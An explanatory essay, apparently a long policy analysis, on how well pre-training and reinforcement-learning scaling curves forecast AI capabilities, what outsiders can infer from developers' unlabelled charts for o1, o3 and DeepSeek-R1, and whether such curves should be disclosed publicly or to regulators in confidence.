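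Ord told 80,000 Hours that each new GPT model felt qualitatively better to the people who used it. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a 70-fold increase cuts the loss by only about 19%. Ord describes the link between compute and this felt improvement as an "unknown scaling relationship". A forecaster who had the published formula could have predicted the loss correctly and still been surprised by how much better the model felt to use.

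The period after GPT-4 may offer another example. Ord believes that the returns to pre-training fell around GPT-4's scale. He cites press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with the model it later called GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, though he acknowledges that others dispute this reading. In his Forethought essay, he suggests that the scaling law might still hold while developers run short of the high-quality text they need to benefit from it. If so, forecasters who projected the pre-training trend several orders of magnitude further used a correct formula but expected too much from it. They would also have missed the gains from RL.

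Lambert also gives reasons to doubt the value of RL curves, although he is writing about how to train models, not about early warning. A pre-training law helps a developer configure a large run that it can't test in advance, but he sees RL laws mainly as a way to compare training methods. He notes in Interconnects that the study by Khatri and colleagues doesn't examine the effects of different training data or show which base model to choose. A developer can change both between models, so a curve that depends so heavily on the recipe may be a poor guide even to the same developer's next model.

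So the sceptics conclude that outsiders lose little when axes are left blank. They would say that a forecaster with every missing number could predict how one training recipe would score on a set of mathematics problems, but would know little more about whether the next model will be dangerous.

Lambert himself is less certain about where RL research will lead. He writes that pre-training laws could have looked just as limited at the beginning, "so we'll see how RL evolves from here". The objection about perplexity is also weaker against RL curves, because they plot success at tasks. In that respect, the RL curves that developers withheld are more informative than the pre-training curves they published.

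### Officials should get the warning in confidence

People can also accept that the curves are informative and conclude that developers shouldn't publish them. If the public can work out from a chart what the next model will do, so can rival developers, who are better placed to act on it. They may respond by moving faster, which would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare. Governments and independent auditors can use a warning without joining the competition. On this view, developers should give them the compute values in confidence and give the public something less precise.

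OpenAI's GPT-4 report outlined this argument in 2023, citing competition and safety as reasons for withholding details and promising to share more with third parties. Lambert's account of RL helps explain the concern about competition. Developers use RL curves to find out which methods deserve a large run, and the experiments are expensive. A rival that saw the curve for the best method, with enough detail to identify the method, could skip some of them. An RL curve depends on the training recipe, which makes it less useful to forecasters but may make it more useful to competitors.

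The worry about speeding up rivals has some historical support. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the pioneers of scaling saw possibilities in the early scaling laws that most academics would have dismissed as too expensive, and that many companies followed once someone had shown how to do it. He doesn't blame publication for this. The followers may have learned more from seeing successful products than from reading the laws. If so, secrecy about scaling curves would slow rivals only a little.

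Charnock and colleagues want developers to report, among other things, what share of internal inference compute goes to models that do sensitive work such as AI research. They say changes in that share could help outsiders estimate what the models can do and how quickly developers are automating research. But they also warn that the figures could reveal a company's research strategy, and that information about model families could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release. If a company disclosed a large shift of compute to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

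They propose giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get high-level summaries or normalised figures, in some cases after a short delay. Regulators, auditors and other trusted third parties would get sensitive details through confidential reports or under non-disclosure agreements. This is more open than confidentiality alone, since the public would still learn in outline what internal models are used for, although details of how autonomously they work would go to trusted third parties. The proposed disclosures don't include scaling curves, but the same arrangement would suit them. A regulator could see the compute axis in FLOP, and the public could see relative values, as it did for GPT-4.

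Ord also wants governments and regulators to ask what developers' best internal models can do. He suggests that governments have had leverage, because developers want fast approval for new power plants and governments could ask for transparency about internal models in return. However, his argument about public understanding is a reason not to keep the answers confidential. If people can't try the most capable models, he writes in the Forethought essay, those models won't change the range of policies people are willing to consider. He expects this to lead to less regulation and a more abrupt shock when the models come out. A confidential briefing could persuade a regulator that new rules are urgent but leave the legislature, which would have to pass them, unaware of the reason. It also wouldn't help independent forecasters or safety researchers.

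Officials would also need to be able to trust what they received. Kwon and Casper object that the confidential reports some laws already require on internal use need only contain summaries, not the underlying data, so regulators must take a company's description at face value. A scaling curve would have the same weakness if the developer chose which runs to plot and nobody checked the compute values.

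### Where the views part

How much harm the secrecy does depends first on how far ahead scaling curves can forecast. If an RL curve predicts only the rest of the run that produced it, outsiders have lost little by seeing charts with blank axes. If it predicts further, the harm depends on how much of the curve outsiders can reconstruct from those charts. Forecasters who can recover its position as well as its slope have lost only some convenience. If they can't, measured capability trends could still give enough warning, provided it comes before a developer's own staff start using the model. The case for confidentiality holds only if officials see enough, early enough and in a form they can check, to act on a warning that the public never gets.

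## How far ahead scaling curves can forecast

The missing numbers on a developer's chart would help forecasters only if the curve continues the same way past its last point. Researchers have extended pre-training curves across thousandfold increases in compute and predicted the loss accurately, though they found particular abilities harder to predict. RL curves have a shorter record, and researchers have mostly tested them over a doubling or tripling of compute.

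### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models trained by the same method, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast used no partial results from GPT-4's own run. A developer can't keep repeating a run that large with different settings until it works, so OpenAI had developed training methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale.

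For the HumanEval programming problems, OpenAI worked from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−mean(log p) = αC^−k

Here p is the pass rate on a problem, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI averaged over groups of problems because the pass rate on a single problem sometimes fell as models grew. As an invented example, suppose a small model's average log pass rate is −3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%, and k is 0.1. With a thousand times as much compute, the average rises to −1.5 and the typical pass rate to 22%.

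These forecasts were very accurate for the group of problems in OpenAI's chart and almost as good for most of the other groups. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems, but that error matters little for early warning. OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems, which matters more because it limited the forecasts to skills that small models already showed occasionally.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome went the other way. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it. The predictions that OpenAI described also did not cover the exams for which GPT-4 became known. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of test takers, while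 GPT-3.5 had scored among the bottom 10%.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues had described the same contrast a year earlier, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Overall loss fell smoothly as models grew, but some skills improved abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the 175-billion-parameter version got about 80% right. Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not predict them.

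Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score on whole answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who had measured accuracy digit by digit could have predicted the jump.

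This helps forecasters who know in advance which skill to measure. OpenAI's average log pass rate is similar, because it shows a rise from 1% to 2% as clearly as a rise from 40% to 80%. But people who use a model, including anyone using it to attack a computer network, need the whole answer to be right, so its usefulness can still change abruptly even when a finer measure shows steady progress.

Forecasters who relied on judgement instead of a fitted curve have also missed large gains. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score that any model would reach on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached about 50%. Google had trained Minerva further on mathematical text and used the most common of many answers it generated for each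 problem. Both steps went beyond ordinary pre-training, so even a perfectly accurate scaling law for ordinary pre-training would probably have missed much of the gain.

### How far researchers have extended RL curves

Khatri and colleagues wanted to make RL as predictable as pre-training. In their S-curve, the exponent B sets how abruptly a run makes its gains around the midpoint, C_mid. When B is 1, a run has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. When B is 2, those figures are 1% and 99%.

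In an invented example, a run starts at a pass rate of 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with B at 1 and the midpoint at 5,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives a pass rate of about 0.46 at 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.58 at 50,000 and 0.60 at 100,000. Doubling the compute from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds just over one percentage point before rounding.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from the training dataset and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate climbs quickly before it settles onto the S-curve. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of RL on a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000. They also fitted 16,000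 GPU-hours of RL on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and continued to 45,000. The later scores closely followed the predicted curve in both cases, and in many shorter runs that they fitted to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000.

These are real successes, but the models had already made most of their gains when the forecasts began. The values that Khatri and colleagues published imply that the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and just under 98% at 100,000. Scout went from 90% to 98%. The second half of the 8-billion-parameter run can therefore have added at most about three percentage points to the pass rate, so a forecast of no further change would have been almost right.

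The predicted ceiling still depended heavily on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same stretch of the 8-billion-parameter run, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. They repeated one training setup three times to estimate how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance, and put the margin at 0.02 either way.

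Forecasting from the lower part of an S-curve is much harder. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without a run long enough to reach it. Their own runs stopped well before that, so they fitted straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis instead of estimating a ceiling. The difficulty shows when the invented run above is compared with a second one that also starts at 0.30 with B at 1, but has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 7,900 GPU-hours. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point up to 5,000 GPU-hours, but at 50,000 the first gives 0.58 and the second 0.65.

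Scaling curves are a limited source of early warning because a new training method is most surprising when developers have barely begun to scale it, which is also when the data are least useful for predicting where its gains will stop.

### Why the recipe matters

In principle, an S-curve describes one recipe applied to one model with one set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues write "fixed model and training data" beneath their equation. Developers rarely keep the recipe, model and problems all fixed.

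The clearest example is the change in numerical precision that raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems commonly use one program to generate answers and another to update the model. Rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the training algorithm depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by switching the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic in both programs. Regulators watching for a pass rate of 0.55 would have correctly concluded from the old version's curve that the old version would never reach it, but the new version could exceed that rate with the same model and problems.

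The effect of such a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from ScaleRL, the recipe that combines their best choices, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, but Scout did worse. An outsider who learned that a developer had adopted the fix therefore still couldn't tell whether it would move the model's ceiling by nine points or not at all.

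Some changes make a run look worse at first but better later. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, instead of about 14,000, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. It also moved the midpoint, where half of the gain has been made, from about 2,500 GPU-hours to more than 11,000. When the run with shorter answers reached its midpoint, the fitted curve for longer answers had made only about 6% of its gain. Someone comparing the two at that stage would have worried more about the run with shorter answers, even though it had the lower ceiling. Bigger batches also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling.

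Runs can also fail in ways that a smooth curve doesn't show. When Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe close to DeepSeek's, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. Another algorithm, GSPO, sometimes collapsed partway through a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout.

A scaling curve can also mislead because of what it measures. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, those scores kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. The two usually rose together, and performance on AIME improved steadily in their largest runs. But they did not set out to measure how well the gains carry over to new kinds of problem, and they say a full account of this is beyond the scope of their work.

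### Larger models and other subjects

A forecast from the first half of a run arrives when the developer has already paid for that half. Outsiders would get more notice if small models could predict the results of large ones, as they did for GPT-4. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried this with 63 RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They used models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and more than 50,000 mathematics problems. For each size of model, they fitted

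log L = −k log C + E

where L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, C is RL compute and E is a constant. The slope k increases with model size but levels off, so each further increase in size brings a smaller improvement in how efficiently the model learns. With an invented k of 0.1, ten times as much compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%.

Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict closely how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Developers could make this kind of forecast before a large run, but this one covered only a little more than a twofold increase in model size. The paper's charts end at around 10²⁰ FLOP of RL compute, while Ege Erdil estimated that DeepSeek-R1 used about 6,000 times as much. An earlier version of the paper (Tan and colleagues, 2025)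 also reported that the error rate of fully trained models did not follow a strict power law as model size increased.

Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues' finding that a power law badly overestimates where a run will end. Both can be right if Tan and colleagues' runs stopped before the curve bent much. Cheng and colleagues explain why a short stretch of training can't settle which formula is right. In their simplified mathematical model of RL with a single training problem, an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis both fit well over a limited range. The error can grow with the square of the range's width, so it stays small in a short run with either formula.

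Their two training runs, one on mathematics alone and one with coding problems added, also test forecasts on other subjects. Both formulas fitted the early steps with an average R² above 0.99 (a perfect fit scores 1). At almost twice the compute, predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average score across all benchmarks. Predictions for coding and planning were much less dependable, and individual benchmarks were more erratic than the average. An excellent fit to past results therefore did not guarantee a good forecast, even for a single doubling of compute.

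Competition mathematics is easy to grade and gives smooth curves, but many of the abilities that worry governments, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, are more like coding and planning. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics brought only marginal gains in code generation and science, and made the larger models worse at a set of logic puzzles.

### Curves for agents

Forecasts of AI agents' abilities would be especially valuable because agents carry out long tasks with software tools, but there is little evidence on how far ahead such forecasts can reach when agents are trained with RL. Khatri and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn tasks to future work. In Interconnects, Lambert notes that their study also leaves out the "very long horizon" RL that people mention when discussing AI solving open scientific problems.

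Cost is one obstacle. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, built tasks that a program can check and that would suit RL, but found it too expensive to run RL for every setting they wanted to compare. They instead trained 849 models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. They fitted a scaling law to the three-quarters of runs that used the least compute, then used it to predict the scores of the rest, some of which used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on a normalised score. The tests used different tools and tasks from the training data, so the forecast held up for somewhat unfamiliar work.

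This is a much longer extrapolation than any of the RL tests above, and it suggests agents' abilities aren't inherently unpredictable. But the law worked because it accounted for how varied the tools, tasks and databases were. A simpler law that used only the number of tasks had an average error of 0.1706, six times as large. If the same is true of RL, outsiders would need a description of the training tasks, as well as compute values on the chart, to make a good forecast.

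Developers of agents often change those tasks as they go. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a family of models that operate computers, charts scores at successive stages of development. Between runs, the team used the latest model to find its weak areas, then refreshed both the examples for imitation and the RL tasks. The scores rose because of both better training material and more training, and the chart can't separate the two. *Agent-World* (2026) plots performance against the number of training environments, the simulated workplaces in which an agent practises. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with almost 2,000, and the gains slowed after about 500. To use that curve, a forecaster would need to know how many environments a developer had and how good they were.

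Research on game-playing programs offers a partial precedent. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier researchers struggled to predict game scores because the scores did not rise smoothly with compute. They replaced the score with the smallest amount of compute needed to train an equally good player, which they called intrinsic performance. The 2026 study fitted laws for the best model size and training settings, and used them to plan an agent that reached a record 54.0% on Craftax, a difficult survival game. Tan and colleagues considered intrinsic performance for language models but did not find an equivalent.

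### A factor of two or a factor of ten

For language models trained with RL, the published tests support forecasts to about two or three times the compute already used, but developers have made larger jumps between models. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If OpenAI's RL compute had grown at a steady rate over the seven months between the announcement of o1 and the release of o3, it would have doubled about every two months. A curve that could forecast one doubling ahead would then have given about two months' notice.

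A forecast made partway through a single run can give far less notice. Khatri and colleagues used 80 chips per run, so the second 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run would take 26 days. On the 4,864 chips of Microsoft AI's largest RL job, the same GPU-hours would take about ten hours. A regulator could do little with a forecast that arrived ten hours before the result.

RL forecasts compare less favourably with the GPT-4 forecast than the accuracy of their fits suggests. OpenAI predicted a large run from separate small ones, while Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues predicted the end of a run from its beginning. Only Tan and colleagues' test of the 72-billion-parameter model resembles OpenAI's forecast, and it covered a much smaller increase in scale. Nobody has shown that longer RL forecasts are impossible. The experiments are expensive, and developers may have run better ones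 in private. Lambert expects researchers to extend the limits of RL scaling laws.

A labelled curve could still be useful over a tenfold increase in compute if forecasters used it to estimate a range instead of a single number. In the invented example, someone with data up to 5,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell whether the pass rate at 50,000 would be 0.58 or 0.65. A regulator worried about a pass rate of 0.60 would have good reason to prepare, while one worried about 0.90 could probably wait. But the range holds only while the recipe stays the same, and a developer about to spend ten times as much on RL has a strong reason to improve the recipe first. For the next generation of models, a labelled RL curve is therefore better evidence that a threshold may be within reach than that it is out of reach.

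### From an open developer's curve to a closed one's

If closed developers won't publish their curves, outsiders might use curves that other researchers have published. The general shape seems to carry over. Tan and colleagues' formula fit both Meta's Llama 3 models and the Qwen2.5 models, each with an R² above 0.99. Khatri and colleagues' S-curve fit both of the models they tested, and it also fit when they trained on mathematics and code together. An outsider can reasonably expect performance in a closed developer's RL runs to rise quickly and then level off if the recipe doesn't change.

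The numbers in the formula carry over much less well. With similar training, the largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on Tan and colleagues' test problems and the largest Qwen model at about 59%. They warn that their fitted values depend on the dataset and its difficulty, and are hard to interpret more generally. In Khatri and colleagues' large runs, which all used versions of one recipe, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.71 and the midpoints from about 1,700 to 11,300 GPU-hours. Scout beat the smaller model's best performance using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Since one team's midpoints varied almost sevenfold, an outsider who borrows a midpoint for a company with a secret recipe could easily be wrong by more than that.

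Part of the variation comes from pre-training. Shen and colleagues trained small models on records of human chess games, then on chess puzzles with RL. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, a model's loss after pre-training was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of RL. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematical text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models that solved more problems within a fixed number of attempts before RL generally solved more afterwards.

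These results suggest that a forecaster could adjust a borrowed curve by testing a closed developer's model before its RL training, to estimate roughly how much RL would improve it. But closed developers seldom give outsiders access to a model at that stage, and they don't have to report its loss. Even with access, the test would tell the forecaster more about gains in the subjects covered by the RL training than in others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

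Several of the researchers behind the public study by Khatri and colleagues did that work at Meta, but the company has disclosed so little about Muse Spark's training that readers can't tell which of the study's numbers apply to it.

An open curve is more useful as a minimum estimate of what closed developers could achieve. Any closed developer can use a published recipe, so a forecaster can assume that one with enough compute and a comparable starting model could do at least as well on the same kind of problem. If an open laboratory found a method that worked unexpectedly well, its curve would therefore be a warning about closed developers too. But the curve gives no upper limit on what a closed developer might achieve with a better recipe, and it doesn't show how much compute that developer has already spent.

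## What outsiders can recover from charts without values

Outsiders have used the few charts closed developers have shown to try to work out how far those developers have already scaled, because another laboratory's curve can't show this. Ord recovered the slopes from OpenAI's charts fairly well. Epoch AI tried to find the number of FLOP behind the charts, but that number remained uncertain by a factor of 60 or more, and later figures from DeepSeek showed that one of the main clues had been badly wrong.

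### The slopes in the o1 and o3 charts

Ord read each of OpenAI's two o1 charts as covering a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold steps. Accuracy on AIME rises from about 33% to 66% with RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with inference compute. He wanted to know how much RL compute would produce the same rise as a hundredfold increase in inference compute, and his answer was 10,000 times as much. The arithmetic is easy to check:

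| Chart | Rise in accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL training | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

If the RL slope is exactly half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase, then 60 points take four tenfold increases, which gives the figure of 10,000. The measured slopes are slightly steeper, so his figure is a rounded order of magnitude. The values implied by both RL charts are still within a factor of two and a half of it.

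Small errors in reading a chart can change the answer a lot, because the slope is in an exponent. If the true endpoints of the o1 training chart were 35% and 64%, the answer would be about 14,000. If they were 31% and 68%, it would be under 1,800.

This method works without compute values because a straight line on a logarithmic axis depends only on ratios. Cheng and colleagues describe such a line as a first-order approximation to the S-curve. With logarithms to base ten, it is

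R(C) = R₀ + b log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain per tenfold. A reader who knows the ratio between two points' compute can find b, but not C_ref, which fixes the curve's position.

Ord used the slopes to derive a rule that multiplying RL compute by ten raises scores about as much as tripling inference compute. He tested it on a separate OpenAI chart that plots scores against tokens used. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but this is weaker support because outsiders don't know how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

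Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, put that step at roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. That is three tenfold increases in inference compute, which correspond to about six in RL compute, or a millionfold increase. Using the o1 slopes in the table, the increase would be closer to 300,000-fold. Ord calls his figure an educated guess, but nobody could afford either increase. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of them with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs.

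### Looking for the missing position

Epoch AI tried to place o1 and o3 on an absolute scale in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was the most promising clue because its benchmark scores were very similar to o1's. If o1 had used the 6 × 10²³ FLOP that Ege Erdil estimated for R1's RL training, then o3, at ten times o1's compute, would have used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI gave several reasons to doubt the first step. o1 cost much more to run than R1, so it was probably a larger model, and each token it generated in training would have taken more compute. DeepSeek might have trained more efficiently because it had fewer chips, or OpenAI might have been more efficient because it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

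Nvidia's figure of about 10²³ FLOP and Microsoft's much smaller figure helped less, because both companies' models had first learned from stronger models. Epoch AI concluded that a good benchmark score doesn't reveal how much RL compute a developer used.

Dario Amodei's essay of January 2025 gave amounts in dollars, which have to be converted to FLOP. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for around $6 million. At that price, Amodei's $0.1 million buys 5 × 10²² FLOP and his $1 million buys 5 × 10²³. The larger figure agrees well with Erdil's estimate for R1, but Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies' models, using Anthropic's own data as a guide. His remark is more useful as an upper limit, because the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies were still working towards spending would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

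Epoch AI thought that o1, and most likely o3, had used less compute for RL than the largest training runs used in total (more than 10²⁶ FLOP), though probably not many orders of magnitude less.

### Six months or fifteen

That conclusion leaves a wide range of possible dates for an important change. Epoch AI expected RL compute to grow about tenfold every few months until it reached the frontier of total training compute. After that it could grow only as fast as the frontier itself, at about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too. If RL compute starts at S and grows tenfold every four months, the number of months until it catches up, t, satisfies

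S × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

If RL compute starts at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it grows 34-fold and catches up in about six months. If it starts at 10²³ FLOP, it grows about 5,700-fold and takes about 15 months. If a harder test had the same slope as the o3 chart, scores would rise by 24 points in the first case and 58 in the second. A forecaster who knew the slope exactly but not the starting compute would not know which rise to expect.

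The growth rate is uncertain as well. Epoch AI allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months, which widens the range to between four and 20 months. It based its central figure on the time between o1's full release in December 2024 and o3's in April 2025. Counting from o1's announcement in September instead gives seven months per tenfold increase, so catching up would take 13 months from the higher start and 32 from the lower one. Measured from o3's release, the possible dates for catching up run from late summer 2025 to the end of 2027.

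### What DeepSeek later disclosed

Erdil had made his estimate in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. He multiplied the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question, the average answer length in tokens and the FLOP per token:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (8 × 37 billion) ≈ 6 × 10²³

The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Erdil allowed eight operations per parameter instead of the usual six because the model's attention mechanism is unusually demanding. He took the number of steps and the answer length from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or answers per step, so he used figures from DeepSeek's earlier work for both. He called this the biggest source of uncertainty and thought the true number of questions might well be half the number he used.

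DeepSeek published a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in *Nature* that September. The revision includes the missing batch size. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplementary material also disclosed R1's training cost for the first time, at $294,000. The table compares Erdil's figures with DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, the first of the two models.

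| R1-Zero's RL training | Estimate, January 2025 | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| Duration | 7 to 8 days | 8¼ days |
| GPU-hours | about 490,000 (implied) | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

These figures explain why Erdil estimated RL training at 20% of pre-training while Khatri and colleagues gave 3.75%. Both percentages describe the run that produced R1-Zero, although Epoch AI later quoted Erdil's figure under R1's name. Adding the 41,000 GPU-hours spent training R1 itself and the 5,000 spent preparing training examples raises the 3.75% to only 5.5% of V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training.

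The difference in units doesn't explain the gap either. Erdil's 20% is a share of FLOP and the 3.75% is a share of GPU-hours, but he assumed that RL would use the chips about as efficiently as pre-training had, so 20% of FLOP would also be about 20% of GPU-hours. His estimate therefore implies about 490,000 GPU-hours. The true number was about a fifth of that, and the whole gap is error in the estimate.

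The choice between FLOP and GPU-hours matters more for DeepSeek's actual training run. With the disclosed number of answers and Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero's RL training comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, it would be about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5%. The estimate was therefore 40 to 100 times too high in FLOP. Erdil had judged even 5% of peak chip speed unrealistically low, but the chips ran at only about 1% to 3% during RL, compared with 23% in pre-training. This made the error in GPU-hours much smaller.

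DeepSeek's description of the run suggests a reason. The system generated 8,192 answers at a time and then trained on them in 16 steps, so the run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an answer of the maximum length allowed for most of the run would take 11 minutes. Many chips were probably partly idle while the longest answers finished. Khatri and colleagues found that a system in which the chips generate answers continuously reached a similar ceiling with much less compute than this kind of arrangement.

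The correction also changes the estimate for OpenAI's models. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1-Zero, the disclosed batch size puts o1 at around 10²² FLOP and o3 at around 10²³. These figures match the 15-month case instead of the six-month one. The correction removes the main reason for preferring the six-month case, but it doesn't establish the 15-month one, because the comparison between R1 and o1 was always a guess.

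R1-Zero's RL could have grown about 26-fold before it matched pre-training in chip time, and 200- to 500-fold before it matched pre-training in FLOP. Chip time is the better guide to when RL becomes expensive, because developers pay for chips even when the chips are idle. A forecaster estimating how much data the model learned from would prefer FLOP.

### Curves that outsiders can measure or check

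Outsiders could rebuild part of o1's inference chart by paying to use the model. Hugh Zhang did this in 2024 and published the results in the code repository o1_inference_scaling_laws. He used o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI offered through its API (the interface that lets customers' programs call a model). The API had no setting for how long the model should reason, so Zhang requested a length in the prompt, recorded how many tokens the model actually used, and plotted its accuracy on AIME problems against that number. The model followed these requests only within a limited range. For larger token budgets, he collected many answers to each problem and took the most common one.

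The result has actual numbers on its token axis, which OpenAI's chart lacks. But it describes a smaller model, and its upper part comes from voting among answers instead of longer reasoning.

Outsiders can't measure a closed model's training curve themselves. They would need several checkpoints from a single RL run and the compute used to reach each one, but customers get only the finished model. Testing a release therefore gives one score for an unknown amount of training compute. The next release may use a different recipe, so its score needn't lie on the same curve.

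Outsiders can recover data from a fully labelled chart, as they did for the Chinchilla scaling law. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the raw data from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, so for *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) they extracted the values for some 240 training runs from a figure and fitted the formula again. The figure marked individual runs by model size and compute, and showed the loss by colour.

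Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants fitted these data poorly and conflicted with the results of their other two methods. Their confidence intervals were implausibly narrow, since intervals that tight would have taken more than 600,000 experiments and the team had probably run fewer than 500. When Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit correctly, all three methods agreed.

The error had stood for two years in one of the field's most influential papers. If OpenAI had made a similar error in fitting its RL runs, outsiders could not detect it from the o1 chart. They could measure the height and spacing of the dots, but they would have no model sizes or FLOP counts to fit a formula to.

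### Objections to the slope estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but advises taking the factor of 10,000 "with a grain of salt", partly because the compute values are missing and the slopes come from a small number of points. The relabelled o1 charts largely resolve the first problem but not the second.

Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. It cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with their best recipe as with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Those runs used far less compute than o1's, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, if a developer doubled the slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000. Epoch AI also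 thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs, and that there has probably been considerable progress since.

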